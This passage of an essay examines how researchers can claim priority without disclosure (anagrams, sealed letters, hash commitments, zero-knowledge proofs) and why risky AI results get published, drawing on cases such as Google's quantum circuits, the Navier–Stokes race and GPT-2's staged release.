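Interns may find it easier to publish a dangerous method than a commercially valuable one. If an intern developed a voice-cloning method at a company with no speech products, her managers would have little commercial reason to stop her paper and would want to keep her goodwill. Only someone worried about fraud would have a reason to object.

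## Can priority be claimed without disclosing the result?

A researcher can prove that she had a result by a certain date without telling anyone what it is. Scientists did this in the seventeenth century, and with modern cryptography it takes a few seconds. But credit also depends on other researchers believing the result and citing it, and they seldom cite work they can't use.

### Anagrams and sealed letters

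In 1676 the English scientist Robert Hooke published a jumble of letters, *ceiiinosssttuv*. Two years later he revealed that they spelled *ut tensio, sic vis* ("as the extension, so the force"), his law of how springs stretch. In 2026 a reader recalled Hooke's trick in a comment on *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, a blog post by the computer scientist Aaronson about a modern way to announce a secret result.

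Isaac Newton used a similar code in the same year, in a letter to the mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz. He sent it through Henry Oldenburg, the editor who had persuaded other investigators to disclose their findings. Newton hid a sentence about his calculus by listing how many times each letter appeared in it. The decoded sentence named only the problem he could solve, not his method. The code didn't prevent a long quarrel over which of them had invented calculus.

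An anagram can also fit more than one sentence. In 1610 Galileo sent Johannes Kepler a scrambled announcement about Saturn, and Kepler unscrambled it into a line of Latin about two moons of Mars. A dishonest author could use this ambiguity to claim a discovery he hadn't made when he published the anagram.

The French Academy of Sciences offers a more reliable method, the *pli cacheté* or sealed letter. The Academy records the date of each letter in a register and keeps the envelope in its archives. According to its *Règlement des plis cachetés* (2004), the purpose is to establish the date of a discovery without publishing it. The deposit confers no patent rights. An author may deposit up to two letters a year and must wait two years before asking a committee to open one. The Academy may open a letter itself after a hundred years.

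The system has sometimes worked as its users hoped. In December 1846 the Academy registered a sealed letter from an American, Charles Jackson, describing how patients who inhaled ether felt no pain. The Academy opened it the following month. Another American, William Morton, also claimed the discovery, and the Academy relied on the letter when it gave each man a prize, according to a history of the sealed letters in *Pour la Science* (2013).

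Wolfgang Doeblin, a German-born mathematician serving in the French army, received credit too late to benefit from it. At the front he worked on an equation for the probable position of a randomly moving particle, and in February 1940 he sent his notebooks to the Academy under seal. He died a few months later. The Academy opened them only in 2000, with his brother's permission, and mathematicians then recognised him as a pioneer. By that time the Japanese mathematician Kiyosi Itô had long since published much of the same theory, and the field had built on his work.

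People deposited more than 18,000 letters between 1735 and 2012 but asked the Academy to open or return only a small fraction. *Pour la Science* suggests that most authors wanted a letter opened only if someone else claimed the discovery. A few had other reasons for secrecy, such as the physiologist Étienne-Jules Marey, who sealed a method of training marksmen in 1885 so that only the French army would benefit from it.

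### How a hash commitment works

*Cryptographic Methods with a Pli Cacheté* (Collins, 2019) proposes using hashes as a modern version of the sealed letter. A hash is a short string of characters that a program, called a hash function, computes from any file. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file.

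Suppose the researcher with the voice-cloning method finishes her paper on 1 May but wants to wait until November to publish it. She could commit to it as follows.

1. She generates a long random value, *r*, and puts it in front of the manuscript, *m*.
2. She runs the combined file through a standard hash function such as SHA-256. The result, *h* = SHA-256(*r* ‖ *m*), is 64 characters long whatever the length of the paper. The symbol ‖ means that one piece follows the other.
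3. She gives *h* to a library, or posts it on a public site that records the date and doesn't let her change it.
4. In November she publishes *r* and *m*. Anyone can compute the hash again and check that it matches the one from May.

The random value matters if a rival could guess the message. Suppose she commits only to the sentence "The method needs *N* seconds of speech", where *N* is a whole number from 1 to 60. Without a random value, a rival could hash all 60 versions to find the match. If she adds a random value of 256 bits, the rival also has to guess that, and there are 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, a 78-digit number. A whole manuscript is much harder to guess than a sentence, but adding a random value is easy. She must keep both the value and the exact file, because she can't prove what she committed to if she loses either.

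The hash alone can verify the file's contents but not its date. Collins argues that proving the date requires a third party, and suggests libraries because they are independent of the journals that judge the work. If the researcher keeps the hash on her own computer until November, it is no better evidence of the date than the manuscript itself.

If an outside party dates the commitment, however, the researcher can show that she had the method before a rival published it. A conference would need this kind of dated evidence before offering scoop protection. The commitment is much quicker than a sealed letter, and she can open it whenever she likes.

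### What a timestamp fails to prove

The Ramanujan Machine (2026), a project that searches for formulas for mathematical constants, used such a system in a July 2026 competition. It invited people to prove a set of formulas, mainly to test what AI could do, and posted a public table listing each submission with the person's name, a SHA-256 hash and the time to the second. The organisers asked participants not to publish complete solutions before 1 August. For formulas that nobody had proved before, they promised to give credit in order of submission.

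The table can show who submitted a file first, but not whether the proof in it is correct. The organisers still had to check each solution, and they prioritised proofs that a computer could help them verify.

Sealed letters could also claim priority for a result that was wrong. In 1701 Johann Bernoulli sent the Academy a sealed but incorrect solution to a problem set by his brother Jakob. Two centuries later the physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, and deposited sealed letters before publishing four of his fourteen notes about them. In 1904 an American physicist, Robert Wood, secretly removed a prism from Blondlot's apparatus, and Blondlot's assistant still reported seeing the rays, which didn't exist.

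A timestamp also doesn't show who wrote the file. Someone who steals a draft can hash it before its author does, and a supervisor can commit to a student's work under the supervisor's name. A timestamp doesn't show that the work was independent either. On 20 July 1869 Louis Pasteur read an Austrian report about a disease of silkworms, and six days later he deposited a sealed letter disputing its conclusions. The date proves what Pasteur thought on 26 July, but someone who opened the letter without knowing about the report could mistake his reply for an independent discovery.

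An author can also seal several guesses and later reveal only the one that turned out to be right. The researcher in the example above could publish 60 hashes, one for each possible value of *N*, and open the correct one after a rival announced the answer. The random values would hide that the other 59 contradicted it.

One participant in the Ramanujan Machine challenge submitted more than twenty hashes, and some hashes appear in the table twice. This may be innocent, since the challenge had many problems and people could improve their solutions, but readers can't tell from the table alone whether the participant was submitting a series of guesses. The table does show names, so readers can see how many files each person submitted, and the organisers could ask for all of them. The Academy's limit of two letters a year makes guessing even harder, but neither precaution helps if people can submit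 under false names.

This problem is less serious for a full research paper than for a prediction. An author can easily seal 60 values of *N*, but she would have to write 60 papers to seal them. A conference could therefore accept a hash of a complete manuscript with its experiments as evidence of priority, but refuse a hash of one sentence.

### Google's zero-knowledge proof

If an author publishes only a hash of her result, readers can't check her claim until she reveals the result. With a zero-knowledge proof, she can convince them immediately. This is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true, without revealing why. The fullest recent test of publishing this way comes from quantum cryptanalysis, the study of how quantum computers could break codes.

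In March 2026 Google's quantum researchers announced an improved circuit (a sequence of operations for a quantum computer) that would help break the cryptography protecting Bitcoin and many other systems. No existing quantum computer was large enough to run the attack. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) reported how large a machine the attack would need but withheld the circuit.

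In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) said they wanted people to be able to check the result without giving criminals a roadmap. They couldn't just ask readers to trust their figures, because a cryptocurrency depends on public confidence, which an unfounded warning could damage. They had also discussed the disclosure with the US government, and they urged other research teams to use the same method.

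*We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, by the computer security company Trail of Bits, explains zero-knowledge proofs with a simple example. A program adds two secret numbers and outputs 5. The person running it can produce a proof that the program ran correctly and gave this answer. Anyone can check the proof, but nobody can tell from it whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

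In Google's version, the secret was the circuit and the program was a simulator that tested it. The simulator ran the circuit on 9,024 random inputs, checked every answer, and counted the operations and quantum bits, or qubits, it used. If the answers were right and the counts were below the stated limits, the program output those limits. Google published the program, a hash of the circuit, and the proof that the program had run successfully. In the comments on Aaronson's post, Craig Gidney, one of the researchers, explained that the proof also shows the hash belongs to the circuit that passed the tests. If Google released the circuit, anyone could confirm that it was the same one.

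Random tests can't completely rule out a mistake, but they are very likely to catch a common one. A circuit that gave the wrong answer for one input in a thousand would have a 0.999⁹⁰²⁴ chance, or about 1 in 8,000, of passing 9,024 independent tests.

The proof covered only one important step of the attack Google reported. Readers had to combine the computing resources needed for that step with published theory to estimate the resources for the whole attack. Google's estimate that a machine could finish in minutes also depended on assumptions about future hardware, which a proof about a circuit cannot confirm.

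### A forged proof and an independent rediscovery

About two weeks after the announcement, Trail of Bits published a zero-knowledge proof that appeared to beat Google's on every measure. The circuit supposedly used none of the most resource-intensive operations, which is impossible. The company had found flaws in the program that tested the circuit and used them to make it understate the resources required. Google's original checking software accepted the forgery, and nobody could have told from the proof alone that the improvement wasn't real.

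Google corrected the program and released a new version in April. The flaws made cheating possible, but Google hadn't used them, so its scientific result was unaffected. For those two weeks, however, a valid proof was weaker evidence than it seemed, because readers could check that the program had accepted a circuit but had to trust that the program had no exploitable mistakes. Few people who understand quantum circuits are also experts in software security. Publishing the program let outsiders find the flaws, so a researcher who uses this method should publish the checking program and expect to repair it.

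The secret lasted 63 days, until André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published his own circuits and their code on 2 June. His circuits needed about 1.5% more qubits than Google's but roughly 10% fewer of the most resource-intensive operations, according to *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026). Gidney congratulated him as the first person to match Google's circuits and concluded, "We should just publish openly."

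Ivezic summarises Gidney's reasons. The secrecy attracted attention to the problem. Knowing that a solution existed made it easier to find one, and criminals could learn from the announcement whom to pressure for the details. The team had also published the main technique in a paper the previous October, so other specialists only had to work out how to apply it.

Aaronson had predicted that other groups might soon find the circuit once they knew it existed. But it is hard to say how much the announcement sped them up. Schrottenloher was already a leading researcher on the same problem and had the earlier paper to work from, so he might have found the circuits that summer anyway. Measuring the effect would require comparing many results that researchers announced early with similar results that they kept completely secret.

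Google withheld its circuits but still persuaded people that they existed and got the credit for being first. Gidney's congratulations and the headlines about Schrottenloher's "reproduced" circuits both assume that Google was first. But researchers who want to build on the work can use Schrottenloher's open circuits, and they will probably cite him instead of Google for the details.

The researcher with the voice-cloning method would find this kind of proof harder to use. She would need a program to judge whether a cloned voice sounds right, whereas her paper relied on human listeners. Running a large model inside a zero-knowledge system could also take an enormous amount of computation, because the system has to prove every step. If she succeeded, the proof would show that her model can copy a voice from a short recording, which would encourage other people to look for the method.

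### How a rumour started a race

A rival can start a race without any formal announcement. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow could develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in finite time. The question was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, had spent most of a year on closely related questions with help from AI models, including OpenAI's. In August 2026 they solved a version of the problem for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. They were planning to polish the paper before releasing it.

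| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge make their breakthrough |
| 22 August | They have a computer-checked proof for the Euler equations |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears a rumour that someone has solved two Millennium problems, and starts work on all the open ones |
| 5 September | Its AI agents solve Navier–Stokes after about 88 hours |
| 6 September | OpenAI finishes checking the proof and contacts Buckmaster and Alpöge |
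| 7 September, just before midnight | Buckmaster announces their results |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes its proof about 12 hours later |

The rumour was wrong, as Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved neither problem. But OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) names the rumour as one of two things that inspired the company's effort, along with the performance of a new internal model that it had been training since late August. OpenAI might well have soon tried that model on famous problems anyway, but the rumour at least affected when it started.

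OpenAI first assigned groups of agents to several problems. Nearly 100 agents solved another version of the Euler problem in about 50 hours, which persuaded the company to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. The group that solved Navier–Stokes had around 10,000 agents working at once. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that language models generate.

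OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would have cost $15 million at the public price of its model GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would have cost $6.5 million, which is consistent with the executives' figure.

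OpenAI and Buckmaster give different accounts of what happened next. OpenAI says it believed the two men had also solved Navier–Stokes, so it offered to announce the results jointly and recognise their priority. It says it then learned that they had solved the Euler problem instead, and it recognises their priority for that result. Buckmaster says OpenAI was willing to let him write the paper about its proof but didn't want Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for a competitor. According to Axios, Buckmaster also alleges that when he threatened to go public, an OpenAI researcher asked him why he would ruin his career.

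Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had learned from his and Alpöge's work which approach to take, or had trained its models on the drafts they had put into its coding tool, Codex. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before its release, and that nobody had accessed the two men's data to solve the problem. It couldn't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. It also pointed out the proofs differed significantly.

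Priority for each result is now fairly clear, though the dispute about conduct is not. Buckmaster and Alpöge have priority for the smooth-force version of the Euler problem, and OpenAI has it for Navier–Stokes. Both teams relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed and published, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. They got that credit because they had published a method that others could use.

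Buckmaster and Alpöge could have shown that they had the checked proof by 22 August by depositing a hash of it with a library that day. They might then have felt less pressure to rush out papers, one of which Buckmaster described as "AI slop". But they would have had to deposit the hash quietly, because posting it under their own names with a description of the problem would have given rivals better information than the rumour did. A hash also could not have stopped OpenAI from solving Navier–Stokes first, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had no finished proof of that problem to hash.

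Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter on 11 September criticising the AI labs for putting competitive speed ahead of checking, attribution and passing on mathematical understanding (Voss, 2026, *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof*).

Willison compares the episode to computer security, where a rumour of a flaw can now be enough for someone to set AI agents searching for it. The same could happen when someone withholds a dangerous result but announces that it exists. Human specialists took two months to work out Google's secret. An organisation with thousands of capable agents may need only a few days, provided it can check the answer automatically and is willing to pay.

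### Credit for results from unreleased models

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that its AI, which the public couldn't use, had solved another famous problem by disproving the Exponential Time Hypothesis, AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, which asks whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. The hypothesis held that the time any algorithm needs to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables.

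Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) dates its discovery ten days earlier, to 16 October. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm with 14 million output tokens and no human input, and staff then worked with Claude on the presentation. Anthropic describes OpenAI's result as independent and concurrent and doesn't claim to have been first. The date alone couldn't establish priority, since OpenAI's model may also have found its proof well before the announcement.

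Anthropic gives the date in its own paper, so readers have to take the company's word for it. If it had published a hash of the algorithm on 16 October, anyone could now confirm that the algorithm existed by then. Both companies could routinely publish such hashes with almost no effort. In December, the companies announced cryptographic attacks without giving exact dates. A hash from each would let them settle later which had a complete attack first, though it would reveal a date by which each attack existed.

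Readers can check the 3-SAT results without using the companies' models. Both companies formalised their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each logical step. Someone must also confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the theorem in the paper. Anthropic had AI models make this comparison, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). Anthropic has published its proof, so mathematicians can make the comparison themselves and use the algorithm without the model that found it.

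A lab can get full credit for a theorem while keeping secret how it built the model. OpenAI worked on Navier–Stokes with an unreleased model that it described as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic credits an unreleased research version of Claude with a new lower bound in work on the Riemann zeta function, which is important in the study of prime numbers. A staff member who isn't a mathematician had prompted the model to work on the problem. Such announcements also advertise the model, and the advertising may matter more to the company than the theorem.

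Outsiders can check the theorem but not the account of how the model found it. They can't rerun an unreleased model to see how often it succeeds or how much help it needs. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes some of the help staff gave an internal model when they ran it on ten research problems in February. They sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, and for some problems they chose the best of several attempts. A reader who saw only the finished proofs couldn't have told how much the staff had contributed.

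OpenAI published all ten of its proof attempts. It thought at least five were probably correct. It was initially confident in another, but changed its mind after outside mathematicians examined it. Publishing only hashes would have dated the wrong proof as securely as the right ones, and the mathematicians couldn't have found the mistake.

A mathematical proof is convincing wherever it came from, but machine learning results rarely are. If the researcher with the voice-cloning method publishes a few cloned recordings and withholds everything else, sceptics may suspect that she recorded the real speakers. She could let reviewers supply the voices and sentences, but they would learn only that the method works, not why.

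Nor does credit for the lab always reach its employees. The 3-SAT paper lists Anthropic as its author, with no individual names.

### Which parts of credit each device secures

The table compares the devices before and after their users reveal anything.

| Device | Date | Belief | Use by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anagram | Weak, because the letters may fit another sentence | Only after the author explains it and others check the result | Only after the author explains it |
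| Sealed letter | Strong, with a trusted archive | Only after someone opens it and checks the result | Only after someone opens and publishes it |
| Hash commitment | Strong, with an outside timestamp | Only after the author opens it and others check the result | Only after the author publishes the file |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Strong, with an outside timestamp | Immediate, if the checking program is sound, but only for the exact statement it tests | Others learn what is possible, but not how |
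| Published proof from an unreleased model | Strong from the day of publication | Strong for the theorem, but not for the lab's account of the model | Others can use the theorem, but not the model |

A hash commitment is the best choice for a researcher who plans to wait a few months. It is nearly free, she can make it without alerting anyone, and it lets her prove later that she didn't copy a faster rival. It won't get her paper into a conference or stop readers from citing the rival, but it would be useful evidence if editors and reviewers were willing to consider it. Most researchers probably don't need anything more complicated.

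A zero-knowledge proof makes sense when people must act on a warning before they can safely see the details. Google wanted cryptocurrency developers to replace vulnerable systems, and the developers had little reason to do so unless they believed the figures. The voice-cloning researcher might want to warn banks in the same way, but she could demonstrate the method to a few of them in private without telling anyone else it exists.

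None of these devices can replace publication for a result that should stay secret permanently. An employer who trusts a zero-knowledge proof might hire its author, but other researchers can't build on a method they have never seen. If someone else rediscovers the method and publishes it, the original author can open her commitment to show that she was first. Researchers who need the method will still learn it from the other paper and will probably cite it.

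## How far do these pressures explain why risky results are published?

A researcher may publish a risky result for reasons other than fear of losing credit. She may believe that science should be open, doubt that the result is dangerous, or expect someone else to publish it anyway. Surveys give some idea of how common these views are, but nobody seems to have measured how much each one affects what researchers publish.

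### What researchers say they want

In 2019 Zhang and colleagues surveyed people who had published at leading machine learning conferences. About 17% of those contacted responded, 524 people in all, and the results were published in 2021. 59% agreed that institutions should review the ethical implications of research before publication. But 84% said that researchers must always share their high-level methods, while only 22% said the same of trained models.

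The researcher with the voice-cloning method could therefore satisfy most of these colleagues by describing how it works and keeping the model private. She would also lose the least credit with this compromise. But the respondents may have been thinking of safety rather than credit, since a fraudster can use a finished model much more easily than a description.

Researchers who support review might still not delay their own papers, because someone can sincerely want every institution to check for harm but refuse to wait alone while her rivals publish.

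*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, larger survey, emailed to 99,516 arXiv authors in the summer of 2024. About 7.6% started the survey, and 4,260 gave usable answers. Two-thirds agreed that people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world effects. Most also wanted advanced AI models to be open source, though the question didn't define that term. When asked what worried them most, respondents mentioned malicious use most often, but it came up in only 11% of answers.

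O'Donovan and colleagues didn't ask whether researchers should ever withhold a result, so the 2019 survey is still the more direct evidence. But it predates ChatGPT and the labs' stricter publication rules.

In a survey of 3,000 researchers by the publisher Elsevier, 68% said the pressure to publish was greater than two or three years earlier, according to InPublishing's *Elsevier's global survey of 3,000 researchers reveals less than half have time* (2025). The survey wasn't specific to AI, and it doesn't show that this pressure led anyone to publish something dangerous.

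### The argument that credit defeats restraint

Hagendorff argues that a scientist needs a long list of publications to advance, so the reward system can work against security concerns. A researcher who delays or withholds a paper loses reputation and may lose the chance to do follow-up work. He thinks the temptation to publish is especially strong in machine learning, where so much is unexplored that people can become well known fairly easily.

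Hagendorff's main example is research on predicting personality from people's online activity. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica later became notorious for using methods that grew partly out of this work. Hagendorff says the scientists would have lost a great deal of reputation if they had kept the research private. He assumes that keeping it private would also have prevented harm, such as the manipulation of elections, but does not estimate how much.

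The Montreal AI Ethics Institute makes a similar argument about "publish or perish", the pressure on academics to keep producing papers. It thinks this pressure crowds out the question of why anyone should pursue a project. It also criticises researchers who make small changes to a rejected paper and submit it to one venue after another until one accepts it.

But the institute also argues that career pressure would help stricter publication rules work. Critics fear a "black market", in which researchers share rejected work elsewhere without proper scrutiny. The institute replies that people with the skills to do risky AI research mostly work at universities and companies, where they need papers in reputable venues to advance, so a paper that no such venue will accept is of limited use to them.

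This reply is only partly convincing. A conference can deny an author the credit that comes from acceptance, but she can still post her paper on arXiv and receive citations if other researchers find it useful.

The institute suggests that reviewers could score a paper's risks. Each risk would have a weight for its severity, and each reviewer would multiply that weight by a likelihood from 0 to 5, then add up the results. Suppose the risks of a voice-cloning paper are fraud, with a weight of 5, and political impersonation, with a weight of 8. One reviewer rates their likelihoods at 4 and 2, for a total of 36, and another rates them at 3 and 1, for a total of 23. The average is 29.5, so the paper passes if the limit is 30. If the second reviewer had rated impersonation at 2, the average would have been 33.5, and the conference could have rejected the paper, sent it to experts or set stricter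 conditions. A one-point difference in one reviewer's rating could therefore decide whether a student gets her publication.

Hagendorff and the institute both show that researchers have a motive to publish risky work, but not how often that motive is decisive, because a researcher who published for some other reason would have received the same credit.

### Three rival explanations

Each explanation predicts that something different would persuade a researcher to wait.

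| Why she publishes now | What should persuade her to wait | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| She would lose credit | Guaranteed priority, or a secure job | Learning that no rival would release the method for years |
| She believes in open science | Very little, unless she changes her principles | Guaranteed priority |
| She doubts the danger | Good evidence that people would misuse the result | Guaranteed priority |
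| She expects others to publish anyway | Learning that no rival is close | A secure job |

The third column of the first row needs a qualification. If no rival is close, a short delay also puts less credit at risk, so the effect of credit is hard to separate from the effect of expecting others to publish. The two are easier to separate when a result is kept secret permanently, because the researcher then loses the credit even if she has no rivals.

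The two explanations also differ on whether researchers would hurry. A researcher who merely thinks publication is inevitable has no reason to rush, because she could let someone else publish, but one who wants credit has to publish first. The evidence that competition makes scientists rush therefore supports the credit explanation, although it comes from other fields.

Some researchers seem to act on principle. The mathematicians who said they would immediately post an algorithm that breaks encryption added, in Hagendorff's account, "It's my right to publish whatever mathematical work I do." Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang, who trained a program to guess people's sexual orientation from photographs, argued that withholding their findings could deprive people of the chance to protect themselves. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* shares its measurements but not its templates, which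 suggests that researchers can publish a finding because they believe in openness and still withhold part of the work.

A few researchers doubt that there is a special problem. Van Miltenburg (2025), in *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation*, surveyed researchers who work on programs that write text. Of the 23 who replied, two didn't seem to see the point of asking about harmful effects. One called it "a ridiculous question" and compared the technology to matches, a hammer and a kitchen sink. Another respondent suggested making as much work as possible open source so that others could examine it critically. The survey went to a mailing list of 400 to 500 members, so the replies can show that these views exist but not how common they are.

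Such doubts can be hard to settle because the necessary evidence may itself be dangerous. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a study of whether AI helps people develop biological or chemical weapons could inadvertently break national security laws or treaties, so researchers often test harmless tasks instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Governments also classify much of the relevant data. A researcher can therefore honestly remain unconvinced, though she may find this easier when her next job depends on the paper. Hagendorff warns that scientists who assess their own work might play down its risks to publish.

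Many researchers also seem to think that AI progress will continue whatever they do. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence was inevitable, and those who agreed were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. An earlier summary of the same survey, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), lists a "sense of technological inevitability" among its main findings. But a researcher who thinks general AI is inevitable need not believe that a rival will soon publish a particular method, such as one for voice cloning.

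Hagendorff makes two objections to the argument that someone else will publish a risky result anyway. First, other people might make the same discovery, but this isn't certain. Second, people imitate restraint as well as recklessness, so one researcher's decision can affect what others do.

Even when others will eventually get a capability, it matters who gets it and when. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a developer deciding whether to let anyone download a potentially harmful AI model. If the developer keeps it private, each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate *λ* per year, by building one, stealing one or using a competitor's. The chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is exp(−*λt*). Release would raise the group's chance of having the capability by then by the same amount. The table applies Commey's baseline rates to one year.

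| Group | Average time to find a substitute | Chance of having one within a year | Increase if the developer releases the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-resourced attackers | 1.05 years | 61% | 39 points |
| Ordinary defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | Very long | Near 0% | Nearly 100 points |

These rates are assumptions, but they show where the argument from inevitability is weakest. If researchers withhold their work, a criminal gang with its own programmers may well get a voice-cloning tool anyway, but a lone fraudster who needs ready-made software may not.

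The model also shows how withholding can backfire, because in this example well-resourced attackers find a substitute sooner than defenders do. That alone doesn't justify release, since opportunistic attackers would gain the most from it. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes broad agreement that people should judge an open model's risk against existing alternatives. Commey's calculation suggests making that comparison separately for each group.

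To help separate these explanations, economists could ask researchers whether they would delay the voice-cloning paper for six months, and randomly vary the details. Some would read that a conference guaranteed their priority, some that the police expected fraudsters to use the method, and some that no other team was within two years of finding it. If the guarantee increased willingness to wait much more than the police warning did, fear of losing credit would probably matter more than doubt about the danger. Researchers may not do what they say they would, but the experiment would still be more informative than asking whether they support review in general.

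### GPT-2 and its imitators

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 illustrates several of these motives. OpenAI released a version with 124 million parameters, or weights, in February 2019, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November.

OpenAI was criticized for withholding its model, and other people tried to build their own versions. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent master's graduates of Brown University, released a copy of similar size, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They argued that others could do the same and that access would help researchers prepare for misuse. They also got a lot of attention for work that would have been much less newsworthy if OpenAI had already released its model.

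Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also built a version that summer and announced that he would release it. After discussing it with OpenAI and others, he decided not to and publicly explained why. His decision fits Hagendorff's claim that restraint can spread, though Gokaslan and Cohen's release shows that it doesn't reach everyone. Leahy's explanation also made him better known, so he didn't have to give up all recognition by withholding the model.

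Withholding the full model therefore delayed determined people by about six months rather than nine. Other organisations were putting text generators online, such as the Allen Institute for AI's Grover, which could write fake news on any topic.

It is unclear whether the delay prevented any harm. OpenAI reported minimal evidence of misuse, but Hagendorff notes that the company mostly watched online communities and could have missed people who kept their plans private. The lack of visible misuse might mean that the model was never very dangerous, that the delay worked, or that OpenAI failed to detect misuse that did occur.

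OpenAI certainly gained attention for how it withheld GPT-2, as well as for the model itself. Partnership on AI cited the staged release two years later as a sign of growing interest in responsible publication, and Commey still calls it the standard example in 2026.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of the model's hacking ability. Only selected organisations could use it, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to secure their software. The model still received a great deal of publicity.

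Outsiders could confirm only some of the abilities that made Mythos famous. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less sure how much better the model was at finding them. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The tightest restrictions therefore lasted about two months, and the attention they brought may have helped Anthropic sell the later model.

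Whatever Anthropic's motives, the case shows that a well-known company can withhold a model and still get recognition for it. Anthropic could let respected organisations use the model and vouch for it. A doctoral student who says she has a dangerous voice-cloning method but can't show it to anyone has no comparable way to convince people it exists.

### Would the proposed remedies work?

In 2021 Partnership on AI made six recommendations. Researchers should report more about their work, including its likely consequences and the computing power it used, and discuss those consequences openly. Research leaders should review projects earlier and commend people who point out harm. Conferences and journals should judge how seriously authors have considered the consequences, and use a separate expert review to decide how to handle dangerous papers.

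The simplest way to give credit for restraint is to commend people who identify risks. This could replace some of the recognition a researcher loses by withholding a result, and make her less afraid of losing funding or a publication if she raises a problem. GPT-2 and Mythos Preview show that restraint can bring recognition, at least for organisations that are already famous. There seems to be no evidence that a university has hired or promoted someone mainly because she withheld a paper.

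The main difficulty with giving researchers credit for withholding results is that they could claim it for results that are weak or don't exist. They might also exaggerate the danger of ordinary work. Partnership on AI worries about the opposite problem, that authors will hide serious risks if admitting them leads to rejection. A fair system would have to reward authors for describing risks honestly without encouraging them to exaggerate.

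Confidential review could deal with false claims, because experts would read the work before anyone gave its author credit. If universities counted a favourable review towards promotion, researchers would no longer need to publish to keep their jobs.

The review committee that Navaie proposes is still largely untested. In a trial on eight published papers, separate raters applied Navaie's scoring system with fairly high agreement (0.79, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance). This suggests that people can use the scores consistently, but it doesn't show that a committee would judge danger well or that employers would trust it. Navaie also recognises that whoever adopts stricter rules first may be at a disadvantage if others don't follow.

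In biology, a US advisory board recommended that researchers remove parts of a study of the H5N1 bird flu virus, then changed its mind after they submitted a revised manuscript. Partnership on AI concludes that it is uncertain whether anyone would have followed the original recommendation. Advising on dangerous machine learning papers would also require many more reviewers, and those who understood a new method best might be the author's rivals.

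Guaranteeing priority to researchers who delay publication would be the most direct way to reduce their fear of being scooped. If a researcher has a 45% chance of being beaten during a six-month delay, reducing the credit she loses by coming second from 59% to 5% would cut her average loss from about 27% to about 2%. No machine learning conference seems to have tried this, so the true effect is unknown.

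Responsible disclosure in computer security is a model for how long to wait before publishing. In Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* (2018), several experts suggested that other computer scientists could wait until a countermeasure was ready. Jack Clark of OpenAI accepted that selective openness would set research back but thought this was worth it. However, Hagendorff points out that some dangerous machine learning results may never have a fix. In those cases, a six-month guarantee of priority would give the researcher no reason to stay silent for longer, and a permanent guarantee would give her priority for something nobody could use.

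Researchers could give vetted readers access to their work before releasing it generally, or instead of doing so. These readers could check the result, prepare defences and cite the paper, so the author would lose less credit than under complete secrecy. Venues that allow restricted access to models or data already make this possible for some papers. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) recommends a similar arrangement for sensitive findings about AI systems that might be conscious.

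Early access reduces harm only if defenders act in time. If both groups act at constant rates, as Commey assumes, the chance that a typical defender has protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before public release is

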